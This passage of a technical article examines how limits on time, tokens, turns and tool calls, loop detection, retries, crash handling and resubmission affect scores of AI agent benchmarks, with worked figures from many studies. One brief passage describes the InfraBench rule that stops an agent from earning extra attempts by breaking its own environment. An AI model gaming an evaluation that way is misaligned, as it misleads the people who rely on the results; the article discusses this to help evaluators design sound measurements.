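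Pinchuk also reports that average performance improves with more time, but his averages can't establish this because he rescales the scores at each time limit so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If all ten models improved by the same amount, the average wouldn't change. A rising average shows that the models in between moved closer to the best one, which could happen even if none of them improved. The 23 of 40 figure avoids this problem because it uses the original scores.

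Neither measure isolates the effect of time, because the agents' instructions changed along with the limit. The instructions for 1,200 seconds focused on XGBoost, a widely used method for making predictions from tabular data, and that advice may have improved an agent's results. A cleaner test would use the same instructions at all three limits and count the timeouts, which the medians leave out.

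### When speed is part of the task

Some tasks have real deadlines. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated smartphone whose clock keeps running while the model writes. In one task, the agent asks a user's colleagues who will order a cab, and if nobody has answered after 3 minutes, it has to order one itself. An agent that finishes late fails the task.

GPT-5 did better on the benchmark as a whole when it reasoned for longer, but worse on the time-sensitive tasks.

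| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Whole benchmark | Time-sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 18.2% | 5.2% |
| Low | 34.6% | 2.3% |
| High | 42.1% | 0.0% |

Froger and colleagues then reran the time-sensitive tasks without counting the time the model took to generate text. GPT-5 at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, so it could do about a third of the tasks but was too slow to pass any of them when generation time counted. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. These are 2025 models, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but comparing the two runs helps separate slowness from inability.

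An evaluator may not want to count every delay. Froger and colleagues paused the simulation while the model responded, then moved its clock forward by a simulated generation time, so that outages and rate limits would not distort the results.

*GPTNT* (2026) offers a similar choice for a game in which two agents work together to defuse a bomb. By default, the bomb's timer runs while the models write, so the team loses time to long deliberation and wordy messages. The alternative mode stops the timer while the models write and deducts a fixed amount of time each turn. An evaluator who runs both modes can see whether a team failed because it was slow or because it couldn't solve the puzzle.

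If speed isn't part of the task, a token limit is usually a better main limit than a time limit. The evaluator still needs a time limit to stop hung runs, but this limit can be several times as long as the slowest successful run in a pilot.

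## Turn and tool-call limits, and agents that loop

A turn limit is easier to apply consistently than a time limit, because a slow model service uses up an agent's time but not its turns. It is also easy to enforce, since the harness only has to count model responses and needs no price list or token records. Some evaluators limit tool calls instead. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for web-search agents, partly because the number of searches determines how much an agent can find out, and partly because it is hard to decide in advance how many tokens a multi-step task should need.

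Neither unit measures a fixed amount of work, though, so the same limit can be generous for one agent and tight for another.

### Ten commands in one turn, or one in each of ten

Suppose a task takes 40 commands. One agent runs a single command per turn, and another runs ten. Prompt sizes are the same as in the earlier example, with each command adding 1,500 tokens.

| | One command per turn | Ten commands per turn |
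|---|---|---|
| Turns | 40 | 4 |
| Tool calls | 40 | 40 |
| Total tokens | about 1.27 million | about 118,000 |

A limit of 20 turns stops the first agent halfway and lets the second finish with 16 turns left. A limit of 20 tool calls stops both halfway. But a tool call isn't a fixed amount of work either, because an agent can write ten shell commands into one script and run it with a single call.

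The second agent costs less to run but is not necessarily better. It has to choose all ten commands before it sees the result of the first, so a mistake in the first can spoil the other nine.

Agents also differ in how many calls they need to reach the same answer. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EpiBench*, gave agents 102 chains of questions, usually four to six per chain, about figures and tables in research papers. For each chain, the benchmark includes a minimal list of tool calls that would be enough. On the chains it completed, GPT-5.2 used on average 1.30 times that minimum and Grok-4.1 used 3.07 times. A limit of twice the minimum would probably have cost Grok-4.1 many of its successes and GPT-5.2 few. (Grok-4.1 completed only about ten chains, so its average is rough.)

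### Doubling a 20-step limit

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supply false or outdated information. In one task, an expense system shows an old total of €850.00, and the agent has to find the true total of €725.46 in an image of the receipt. The standard limit is 20 steps, where a step is roughly one turn.

The reference solutions take 7 to 18 steps, so the limit is 1.1 to 2.9 times the number of steps needed. On 49 of the 600 tasks, this ratio is below 1.5, the minimum that Buchanan and colleagues required when they repaired time limits on Terminal-Bench.

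Six models attempted all the tasks again with 30 and 40 steps.

| Model | Solved, 20 steps | Solved, 30 steps | Solved, 40 steps | Stopped by the 20-step limit | Stopped by the 40-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.2% | 25.7% | 27.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.8% | 20.7% | 21.3% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.3% | 26.0% | 27.2% | 40.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.5% | 23.5% | 25.0% | 24.7% | 0.3% |
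| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.8% | 19.0% | 29.2% | 66.8% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 89.2% | about 44% |

Claude Opus 5 reached the 20-step limit on only three tasks, yet it solved 11 more when the limit doubled. The old limit can account for at most three of those. The rest probably come from ordinary variation between runs, or from the agent working differently because it had more steps. (Lai and colleagues describe the limit as "communicated", so the agents presumably knew it.)

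Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash both ran out of steps on most tasks, but for different reasons. Gemini 3.5 Flash used many of its extra steps to reread files and repeat commands, and even with 40 steps it reached the limit on about 44% of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash used its extra steps productively, and with 60 steps it solved 30.7% of tasks and reached the limit on only 3.3%. When the limit rose from 20 to 40, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved roughly one more task for every four it had previously run out of steps on, compared with one for every nine for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

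Gemini 3.8 Flash's score rose by 6.2 points between 20 and 30 steps, by 10.2 between 30 and 40, and by only 1.5 between 40 and 60. Lai and colleagues explain that the model investigates at length before it changes anything, so a run that stops halfway has accomplished little. The scoring also requires every required check to pass before a task counts as solved. For the four Gemini models with a published breakdown of failures, the figures imply that none of the runs cut off at 20 steps passed, whereas 11.8% of timed-out runs on Terminal-Bench did.

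The step limit also changed which model scored higher. Gemini 3.7 Flash led Gemini 3.8 Flash by 7.5 points at 20 steps and by 7.0 at 30. At 40 steps, Gemini 3.8 Flash led by 2.0 points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18). With 60 steps, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 30.7%, which was 3.5 points above Gemini 3.7 Flash's score with 40 (p = 0.01). Although those limits differ, Gemini 3.7 Flash ran out of steps on only 2.5% of tasks at 40, and solving all of them would have raised its score to only 29.7%.

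Raising the limit from 20 to 40 steps increased Gemini 3.8 Flash's total bill from about $340 to about $610. But the model solved 175 tasks instead of 77, so its cost per success fell from $4.44 to $3.50. Gemini 3.7 Flash's cost per success rose from $2.51 to $2.80. A buyer who cares mainly about cost might still prefer the older model.

The main results also compare models under different limits. GPT-6 Astra leads with 28.7%, 3.5 points ahead of Claude Opus 5, but it had 40 steps and the other models had 20. With 40 steps, Opus 5 trails GPT-6 Astra by 1.7 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores slightly higher than both. GPT-6 Astra averaged 26 model calls per task, so a 20-step limit would have stopped many of its runs. None of these gaps is large, given standard errors of nearly 2 points on each score.

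Scoring only the parts of each task that the agent reached can show how much a limit affects a ranking. On the checks scored by a judge model, this moves Gemini 3.7 Flash from ninth to third among 11 models. The adjustment is probably too generous, because it leaves out the parts an agent didn't reach, which may be the hardest.

### When more calls stop helping

EpiBench gives agents 10 steps per question by default, and one more response to answer if they run out. When Dong and colleagues raised the limit from 5 to 10, success rose and failures caused by the limit fell sharply. Raising it to 15 barely changed success and reduced those failures only a little.

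This requirement looks much lower than CLASHarness's partly because EpiBench's limit resets with each question. On a chain of five questions, with tools available for the first four, a limit of 10 allows up to 40 steps in total.

Another rule may have caused part of the plateau. In chains that test memory, the agent can't use tools on the last question and has to answer from what it has already collected. A chain counts as solved only if every answer is right, so a mistake on that question fails the whole chain, however many calls remain. GPT-5.2 answered 87.6% of the earlier questions correctly but only 59.4% of the final ones. When Dong and colleagues allowed tools on the last question, success rose substantially. The flat result between 10 and 15 therefore shows only that the agents had little use for more calls on the questions where they could use tools.

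Dong and colleagues describe the limit as a number of steps in one place and a number of tool calls in another. The agent writes code to call its tools, so a single step could contain several calls. Anyone reproducing the result would need to know whether the harness counted steps or tool calls.

### Telling agents how many calls remain

Agents often stop well before they reach a limit. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question on the web-search benchmark BrowseComp. It averaged only 14 searches and fewer than two page visits. It usually stopped because it had settled on an answer or got stuck, so a higher limit would have changed little.

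They then added a short message after each tool result, giving the number of calls used and remaining. Across three models and three sets of search questions, accuracy rose in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Many of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, but it is unlikely that all nine would be positive by chance.

The effect on BrowseComp was clearest with a tight limit.

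| Agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Searches made | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told its remaining calls | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| Not told its remaining calls | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| Told its remaining calls | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

The informed agent matched the uninformed one with a tenth of the limit, but it saved only about 40% of the searches and 31% of the cost, because the uninformed agent had left most of its 100 calls unused.

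The count may not explain all of the benefit. The first message also included advice on using tools at different budget levels, and each later one included an instruction to make the best use of what the agent had. A message that said only "7 searches left" might help less. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may manage their budgets better or worse.

Knowing the limit doesn't guarantee that an agent will finish within it. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of steps on two-thirds of the CLASHarness tasks, though it may not have known that it had only 20.

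An evaluator can tell an agent how many tool calls it has left or give it the figures to work that out. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares these two kinds of prompt, giving a model $10,000 to spend on tool calls across 500 questions. If each call costs $200 and the model has made 30, the first prompt states that 20 calls remain, while the second gives only the budget, the price and the number of calls made. A model that does badly with the second prompt may have planned poorly or just got the arithmetic wrong, so evaluators who tell agents their limit should publish the wording of the message.

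### How agents get stuck

Turn limits also stop agents that repeat themselves without making progress. Each turn re-sends a growing history, so loops late in a run use many input tokens. If the agent in the earlier example gets stuck after turn 20 and continues to a limit of 100 turns, it uses 96% of its input tokens while stuck.

The simplest loop is an agent repeating a command that keeps failing. Suppose an agent tries to install a package on a machine with no internet access. It sees only that the download failed, so it tries again. After several attempts, its recent history is mostly the same command and error, which makes another attempt more likely because language models tend to continue patterns in their input. Compaction can make this worse if the summary leaves out the failed attempts, because the agent then has no record of them.

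Gemini 3.5 Flash's runs show what this kind of repetition can cost. With 20 steps and high reasoning effort, the model cost $712 over the 600 tasks and solved 18, or $39.54 per success. GPT-5.6 Luna's cost per success was $0.72. About $635 of the $712 went on the 535 runs that reached the limit, if those runs cost about as much as the average, and none of them passed. Not every one was necessarily a loop. (Lai and colleagues also give a cost of $8.69 per success with 40 steps, but that implies a smaller total bill for runs that used more than twice as many reasoning tokens, so the two figures aren't comparable.)

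At low reasoning effort, the same model solved 13.5% of the tasks with 20 steps, about as many as it solved at high effort with 40. Thinking for longer seems to have led the model to repeat actions. Lai and colleagues suggest instead that it left less room for useful actions, but a step counts once however long the model thinks, and at high effort the agent took nearly 20 actions per task.

An agent can also alternate between two states. The login repair could have a third test, which requires that employees can sign in through their company's system without a password. When the agent rejects missing passwords, this new test fails, so it allows them again and the original test fails. Each edit fixes the error the agent has just seen, so it looks like progress. The loop is most likely when the agent runs only the test that failed last, or when it no longer has a record of why it made the previous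 edit.

Other loops start after the agent has produced an answer. Some harnesses respond to every submission with a request to reconsider. If the agent has no better idea, it keeps resubmitting the same answer in slightly different words. In the runs of McFadyen and colleagues, the harness asked the agent to either refine its answer or try a substantially different approach, and the request did not give it the option of saying that it had finished.

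Endless checking is similar, except that the agent never submits. It has a working repair but keeps rerunning the tests and rereading the files. Instructions to be thorough encourage this, especially when the task doesn't specify how much checking is enough. Liu and colleagues produced a controlled version of this behaviour. Whenever an agent proposed an answer, their harness reminded it of its unused calls and prompted it to keep searching, until the agent had declined to use a tool five times in a row. Accuracy rose with the extra searching at first, then levelled off.

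Sub-agents can multiply the resources that any of these loops uses. If every sub-agent receives the same instructions and tools as the main agent, it can start more sub-agents. With three sub-agents per agent and four levels below the main agent, one run contains 121 agents. A limit of 20 turns per agent would allow 2,420 turns in total. The harness therefore needs a limit shared by all agents in a run, as well as a maximum depth or a rule that sub-agents can't start others.

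### Stopping a loop early

A turn limit ends a loop only after the agent has used every turn. Evaluators can try to detect the loop sooner, but they risk stopping agents that aren't stuck.

An exact-repeat counter stops a run, or warns the agent, after the same tool call has appeared several times in a row. It takes little compute and catches an agent that keeps retrying the same failing installation. It misses alternating edits, because each differs from the one before, and failing commands that the agent changes slightly each time. Comparing each call with the previous ten, instead of only the previous one, would catch the alternating edits.

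The counter can also stop useful work. An agent that runs the same test after every edit repeats a command for a good reason, so the counter should reset whenever the files change. An agent waiting for a long build may check its status every minute and get the same result each time. A tool that returns only when the build ends avoids these repeated checks without loosening the limit.

A progress check measures results instead of comparing commands. The harness might stop an agent if, in the last 20 turns, no additional test has passed or the agent hasn't read or changed a new file. This can catch loops in which every command is different, but investigation often produces nothing measurable until near the end. If a rule like this had stopped Gemini 3.8 Flash after 20 steps without a completed change, the model could have lost many of the 98 extra tasks it solved with 40 steps. A check that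 uses the scoring tests also needs to stay hidden from the agent, because a warning that no new test has passed would give it feedback that other agents don't get.

A spending alarm alerts a person when a run becomes unusually expensive, for example when it costs three times as much as the median successful run. The person can read the record and see whether the agent is stuck. An alarm at twice the usual cost would probably go off too often, since Bai and colleagues found about a twofold difference between the cheapest and most expensive of four identical runs. The evaluator also has to write down in advance what justifies stopping a run. Otherwise the person on duty might be more patient with one model than another, and the limit would differ between them. (An alarm that halts the whole evaluation has a further drawback, because the remaining tasks then go untested.)

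### The repetition guard and how runs ended

McFadyen and colleagues used a rule they call a repetition guard to stop agents that repeated an answer. After each submission, the guard checked the latest unbroken series of turns that contained only submissions. If there were at least three, it used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the submissions were equivalent.

On most tasks with tools, any command between two submissions starts a new series. This makes sense where the harness checks the agent's files, because an agent may edit a file and then submit a new answer with the same closing message. On FrontierMath, however, the submission itself contains the whole answer, and the guard compares submissions even if the agent ran calculations in between.

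The table shows how the runs ended with and without oracle feedback, which on HealthBench was the answer's score.

| Benchmark | No feedback: repeated answer | No feedback: out of tokens | Oracle feedback: correct | Oracle feedback: repeated answer | Oracle feedback: out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 100.0% | 0.0% | – | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 98.1% | 1.9% | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% |
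| FrontierMath | 94.2% | 5.8% | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 92.1% | 7.9% | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.5% | 34.5% | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% |

Without feedback, the guard stopped between 92% and 100% of runs on four of the five benchmarks. This doesn't mean that nearly all the agents malfunctioned, because a run without feedback could end only by repetition or by running out of tokens. An agent that had solved the task and had nothing to change had to keep submitting the same answer until the guard stopped the run. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, scoring only the last submission gave the same solve rate as counting any correct one, as one would expect if agents found an answer and kept it.

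A repeated answer is better evidence of a loop when the agent receives oracle feedback. On the four benchmarks with right and wrong answers, the agent sometimes submitted equivalent answers after learning that its answer was wrong. This happened in 46.2% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam and 21.0% on Terminal-Bench.

Terminal-Bench also had unusually many runs that used up their tokens. McFadyen and colleagues attribute this to longer attempts with more commands. The guard's rule may also contribute, since an agent can avoid triggering it indefinitely by running one trivial command between identical submissions. SWE-Bench Pro used the same rule and had far fewer runs that exhausted the budget, but its token limit was three times as high, so the comparison doesn't show whether the rule contributed.

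### When the guard becomes a limit

A repetition guard can stop a run that is making slow progress. On FrontierMath, the agent submits a short program that has to compute its answer within 30 seconds. Suppose an agent finds the right formula and submits three programs in turn, which take four minutes, 90 seconds and 40 seconds. The scorer marks all three wrong because none finishes in time. A judge could reasonably call them equivalent, since they use the same formula to compute the same number. The guard would then end the run before the agent could submit a fourth version that takes 20 seconds and would pass.

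HealthBench may have a similar problem. Its answers are long medical advice graded with partial credit, so adding one missing warning can raise the score even if the rest stays mostly the same. If the judge treats the two versions as equivalent, the guard prevents further improvement. Agents achieved 90% of their gain from resubmission within three submissions, and the third submission is also the earliest the guard can stop a run. The gains may have ended because the agents had nothing to add or because the guard stopped them.

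McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be more reliable on some benchmarks than others, which would make the guard stricter on some of them. Like a turn limit, the guard can therefore lower scores by different amounts on different tasks, but it doesn't appear in a report as a number of turns or tokens.

An evaluator can measure how often a later submission succeeds by having the guard record when it would have stopped a run, but letting the run continue. McFadyen and colleagues applied their guard afterwards to some runs that it had missed. Runs like these can provide the same measurement because they also continue past the point where the guard would have stopped them.

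Suppose a guard would have stopped 200 runs, and letting them continue costs another $10 each and produces four more successes. Each extra success then costs $500. That is a poor deal for a company that usually pays $25 per success, but it may be worth paying to find out whether a model can carry out a dangerous task at all.

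## Retries, resubmissions and fresh attempts

An evaluator can also limit how many tries an agent gets, but people use the word "retry" for four different things. The login repair illustrates all four.

An infrastructure retry repeats a request or a whole run after something other than the agent has failed, so that the failure doesn't distort the measurement. If the model service is busy and rejects a request, the harness waits a few seconds and sends the same request again, leaving the agent's history unchanged. If the container crashes partway through a run, the harness has to start the whole run again.

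Resubmissions and fresh attempts give the agent another chance. In a resubmission, the harness lets the agent continue the same run after handing in a failed solution, such as a repair that still lets a missing password through, and hand in another. In a fresh attempt, the harness starts a new run in a clean copy of the task, and the agent has no memory of the first. The evaluator then usually counts the task as solved if any of the runs succeeded.

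Infrastructure retries should leave the score where it would have been if nothing had broken. Resubmissions and fresh attempts change what the score measures.

### Repeating a failed model call

Model services reject requests that arrive too quickly. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Concurrency*, Inspect then waits 3 seconds before it tries again and roughly doubles the wait each time, up to 25 minutes for the tenth retry and 30 minutes for each later one. The growing waits (exponential backoff) give an overloaded service time to recover. The first eight add up to nearly 13 minutes, which would use up most of a 15-minute limit on clock time.

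By default, Inspect retries failed requests indefinitely, so a long outage leaves runs hanging instead of failing. The evaluator can cap the number of retries or their total time. The OpenAI and Anthropic client libraries also retry twice on their own, so a cap of ten retries could allow up to 33 requests.

After a rate-limit error, Inspect also cuts the number of requests it sends in parallel by a fifth. It doesn't do this after a server or network error, because sending fewer requests wouldn't end an outage. If many runs share very few connections, a run may wait so long between turns that its prompt cache expires, which raises its cost.

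Repeating a failed call doesn't bias the results only if the failure had nothing to do with the model's response. A rate-limit error meets this condition because the service rejects the request before the model writes anything. A request that times out after ten minutes may not, because the model may have been writing an unusually long response. In that case, the harness repeats the call until a response is short enough to arrive in time. A refusal isn't an infrastructure failure, so repeating the request until the model agrees changes what the evaluation measures.

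### When a whole run crashes

By default, Inspect stops the entire evaluation at the first run that ends in an error. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors*, the evaluator can instead tolerate errors in, for example, up to 10% of runs, re-run each crashed run a set number of times, or score whatever the agent had produced before the crash. A separate command resumes a stopped evaluation and re-runs only the parts that failed. For large batches, the institute's *inspect eval-set* lists a default limit of ten such retries.

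If the evaluator tolerates errors and does nothing else, crashed runs drop out of the score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* gives an example in which one answer is right, one is wrong, one run has an error and one grader's verdict is unreadable. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1 out of 2. If the error happened while the agent was working and the evaluator chose to score the unfinished work, the accuracy could be 1 out of 3.

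Dropping crashed runs can bias the results because long runs are more likely to crash than short ones. If a run has a 5% chance of crashing in each hour, a one-hour run crashes 5% of the time and a 12-hour run 46% of the time. Long tasks also tend to be harder, so the missing runs come mostly from the tasks that the agent is least likely to solve.

Suppose an agent solves 80% of an evaluation's 100 short tasks and 20% of its 100 long ones. Half of the long runs crash, whether or not they would have succeeded.

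| What the evaluator does with the 50 crashed runs | Successes | Runs counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing crashed (true rate) | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Leaves them out | 90 | 150 | 60% |
| Counts them as failures | 90 | 200 | 45% |
| Re-runs them until they finish | 100 | 200 | 50% |

Re-running each crashed run once isn't enough here, because half of the re-runs crash too. That leaves 25 long runs missing, and the score is 54% if the evaluator excludes them or 47.5% if they count as failures. If re-running is too expensive, the evaluator can average the success rates for short tasks (80 of 100) and long tasks (10 of the 50 that finished), which again gives 50%.

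Re-running gives the right answer in this example only because crashes are equally likely in runs that would succeed and runs that would fail. But stuck agents tend to run longer, so their runs crash more often. An agent might solve a task half the time, taking two hours when it succeeds and ten when it fails. With a 5% chance of a crash per hour, about 90% of the two-hour runs finish but only 60% of the ten-hour runs. An evaluator who re-runs each crashed attempt until one finishes will record a success rate of about 60% instead of 50%.

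Resuming a crashed run from a saved point avoids this, because the agent continues the same attempt instead of starting a new one. According to the UK AI Security Institute's changelog, a recent change to Inspect makes retries resume from the latest checkpoint.

Crashes can be common enough that the rules for handling them matter. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up existing programs, scored 768 runs for its eight main agents. It left another 349 runs unscored because of infrastructure problems, including 215 in which the model service was still failing after all retries.

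A score is hard to interpret when runs are missing. In *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared nine harnesses on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and scored only the runs that their system had marked as OK. With GLM-5.3, the published percentages are consistent with 115 tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the best harness scored 84.72%, which matches 61 successes in 72 runs and no other number of runs up to 115. If it attempted all 115 tasks once, 43 runs are missing, and in the worst case, where all of them failed, its score would fall to 53%. The published score alone can't rule this out.

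### Whose failure was it?

Re-running crashes is fair only if the evaluator can tell a crash from a failure by the agent. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and the evaluator re-runs every failure once. The first pass solves 40 tasks and the second solves 24 of the remaining 60, so the score rises to 64%. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) makes the same point in describing its harness, which retries only infrastructure failures, records why each earlier attempt failed, and reports scores with and without the retries.

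The two kinds of failure are sometimes hard to distinguish. If an agent fills a server's memory or deletes a network route, the run may end with an error that looks like an infrastructure problem. *InfraBench* (2026), in which agents repair computer clusters, classifies failures by whether the agent has started work. The evaluator retries any failure during set-up without scoring it. After that, every failure counts, so an agent can't earn another attempt by breaking its own environment. If the damage prevents the grading program from running, the agent gets zero.

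This rule is strict because even a machine fault counts against the agent once the run has started. *Accelerate Bench* does not count most machine faults against the agent, but it does count running out of memory. But Anthropic found on Terminal-Bench that whether a run is killed can depend on how the machine enforces its memory limit.

Some software counts infrastructure failures against the agent but leaves out some of the agent's own failures. *Rollout Cards* (2026) audited the code behind several agent benchmarks and found that SWE-bench counts a container failure as a failed task but removes a task from the total if the agent submits an empty patch. Under this rule, an agent that solves 40 tasks, fails 40 and submits an empty patch for 20 scores 50% instead of 40%.

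Even automatic retries of errors can favour some tasks over others. Inspect's documentation describes a bug in the agent's code that only certain inputs trigger. Those inputs get extra attempts, so the agent has a better chance on them than it should. The UK AI Security Institute recommends checking whether retried runs have noticeably different results from the rest. A failure in the grader can have a similar effect, because Inspect may then re-run the agent as well as the grader.

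A replacement run should also use the same settings as the original. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) repeated affected runs on a clean account with the same configuration and task. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' harness normally cut each tool result to 2,500 characters but could show the agent up to 8,000 in runs that filled gaps on τ-bench.

The evaluator also needs to choose which runs count without using their scores. *Accelerate Bench* had 65 more valid runs than it needed and kept the three most recent for each agent and task.

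Coverage is the share of planned runs that received a score, and reporting it lets readers see how far missing runs could have moved the result. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) scored 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs in its additional experiments. If the 11 missing runs had all succeeded or all failed, the overall success rate could have changed by about half a percentage point.

### Submitting another answer

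Many harnesses let an agent try again within a run. The built-in agent in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* has a setting for this, and one Inspect example allows three attempts at each hacking task. The agent keeps its history and files between attempts, so it can build on its earlier work.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much this helps in their study of large token budgets. The table shows the rise in success rate, in percentage points, from the first submission to the point where further submissions stopped helping.

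| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback | Average gain | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (without / with feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 17.3 | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 3 / 3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 10.4 | 14 / 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 3 / 3 |

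On Humanity's Last Exam, oracle feedback roughly doubled the success rate, from about 24% on the first submission to about 50%. The agent had no tools on this benchmark, so its main option after being told an answer was wrong was to think of another. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, which an agent could have solved by trying every option.

Feedback helped mainly by keeping agents searching. Among runs that eventually succeeded, those with feedback didn't reliably need fewer submissions, and on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro they needed slightly more. Feedback had a statistically clear effect on success only on these two benchmarks. On the other three, the differences in the table could be due to chance.

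The HealthBench results look odd beside the earlier ones because a far larger token limit added only 0.3 points, while resubmission added 14.2. HealthBench answers are short, so an agent can probably submit three within the usual limit of 16,000 tokens and get the gain from resubmission without the extra tokens.

All of these gains depend on counting the best answer, even in runs where the agent had no feedback. In those runs, neither the agent nor a user would have known which answer was right. Scoring only the first submission removes the gain by definition. Scoring only the last lowered most results too, but on SWE-Bench Pro the agent's final version kept the full 12.7-point gain, so a user could get it without an answer key.

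*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) uses a rule that matches this distinction. If the agent has tests to check its work against, any attempt that passes them counts; otherwise, only the last attempt counts.

The table may still exaggerate the value of resubmission compared with a well-designed evaluation that allows a single answer. An agent that is told it can submit only once may check its work for longer first, which would raise its first-submission score.

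Checking answers repeatedly is also risky if the check changes the environment. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a grading program that altered the state it was supposed to inspect and did not restore it. This raised the recorded success rate from 65.5% to 94.3% and changed the ranking of the leading agents. An evaluator can catch such faults by grading the same finished run twice and comparing the results.

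### When does a user have a truthful checker?

Oracle feedback is realistic when the agent can learn from something outside the model whether it has succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues give code execution, formal proofs and reliable tool results as examples. An attacker who tries to log in to a server learns at once whether the password worked, so a hacking evaluation that confirms each success gives the agent little information it wouldn't have had anyway.

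In software, a developer can run the tests that already exist, but the hidden tests of a benchmark such as SWE-Bench Pro check the behaviour that is missing or broken, so feedback from them gives the agent information that the developer may not have. In the login repair, the agent would learn that its code still mishandles some input, even if the developer had not yet thought to test a missing password.

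Such a checker rarely exists for open-ended expert questions. Anyone who could check 13 successive answers to a question from Humanity's Last Exam would already know the answer. The result with feedback shows that the right answer was often among those the model could produce, but the result without feedback is closer to what a user would experience.

Outside an evaluation, checking whether an attempt worked may also have consequences. A support agent could learn from a customer's complaint that it refunded the wrong amount, but the mistake would already have done harm. A failed login may alert a system's defenders. To represent such cases, an evaluator could allow feedback but limit the agent to two or three submissions.

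### Starting again from scratch

Evaluators usually report fresh attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds. If an agent solves a task with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The evaluator doesn't know p, so it has to estimate pass@k from a number of runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces the standard formula to Chen and colleagues, who introduced it for testing code-writing models. If c out of n runs succeed, then

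pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only failures. For example, if 3 of 10 runs succeed, there are 252 ways to choose five of them, and 21 of these groups contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. If there are fewer than k failures, every group contains a success, and the estimate is 100%.

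The formula assumes that the runs are independent, so it wouldn't apply if a later run could read files left by an earlier one. *Beyond Pass@k* adds that n should be well above k, because otherwise the estimate depends heavily on a few runs.

pass@2 is also what an evaluator reports by accident when it re-runs every failure once. In the earlier example, 1 − 0.6² gives the same 64%.

An unreliable agent can have a high pass@k. Suppose model A always solves 50 of 100 tasks and never solves the others, while model B has a 30% chance on every task. Model A leads by 50% to 30% on a single run. With ten runs per task, A still solves 50%, but B solves about 97% at least once. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that training can also raise either the single-run score or pass@k while lowering the other, and recommends reporting pass@k for a range of k from 1 to 256.

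### One deep run or ten shallow ones

Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, so comparing pass@10 with pass@1 at the same limit per run is a poor way to judge whether fresh attempts are worth the money. McFadyen and colleagues instead compared one run that could use the benchmark's whole token budget with ten runs that could each use a tenth of it. They could cut the recorded runs short, so they didn't need new ones.

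| Benchmark | Total tokens | One deep run | Ten shallow runs | Total above which ten runs did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 0.501 | 0.784 | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 0.417 | 0.606 | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 10 million | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9–10 million |

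The last column explains much of the difference. A shallow run on Humanity's Last Exam needs only about 22,000 tokens to be useful, because the agent has to think and answer. A shallow run on SWE-Bench Pro needs 2 to 3 million, because the agent has to read the code and run the tests before it can repair anything. If ten runs each get less than that, most of them will end unfinished.

The reported gain on HealthBench is probably too large. McFadyen and colleagues counted a score of at least 0.38 as a success, and the model that judged the answers was often wrong. Where two stronger judges roughly agreed, the differences between its scores and theirs had a standard deviation of 0.24. With ten runs, a single upward error is enough to pass, and downward errors on the other runs don't undo it. The errors therefore don't cancel out, although McFadyen and colleagues argue that they do because they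 go up about as often as down. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, an answer that deserved 0.30 would pass about 37% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would pass about 99% of the time. The errors actually cluster on certain questions, so their effect is smaller than in this calculation.

The judge for Humanity's Last Exam was far less likely to accept wrong answers. In a recheck, it accepted only one of 2,186, so such errors can't explain a rise from 0.417 to 0.606.

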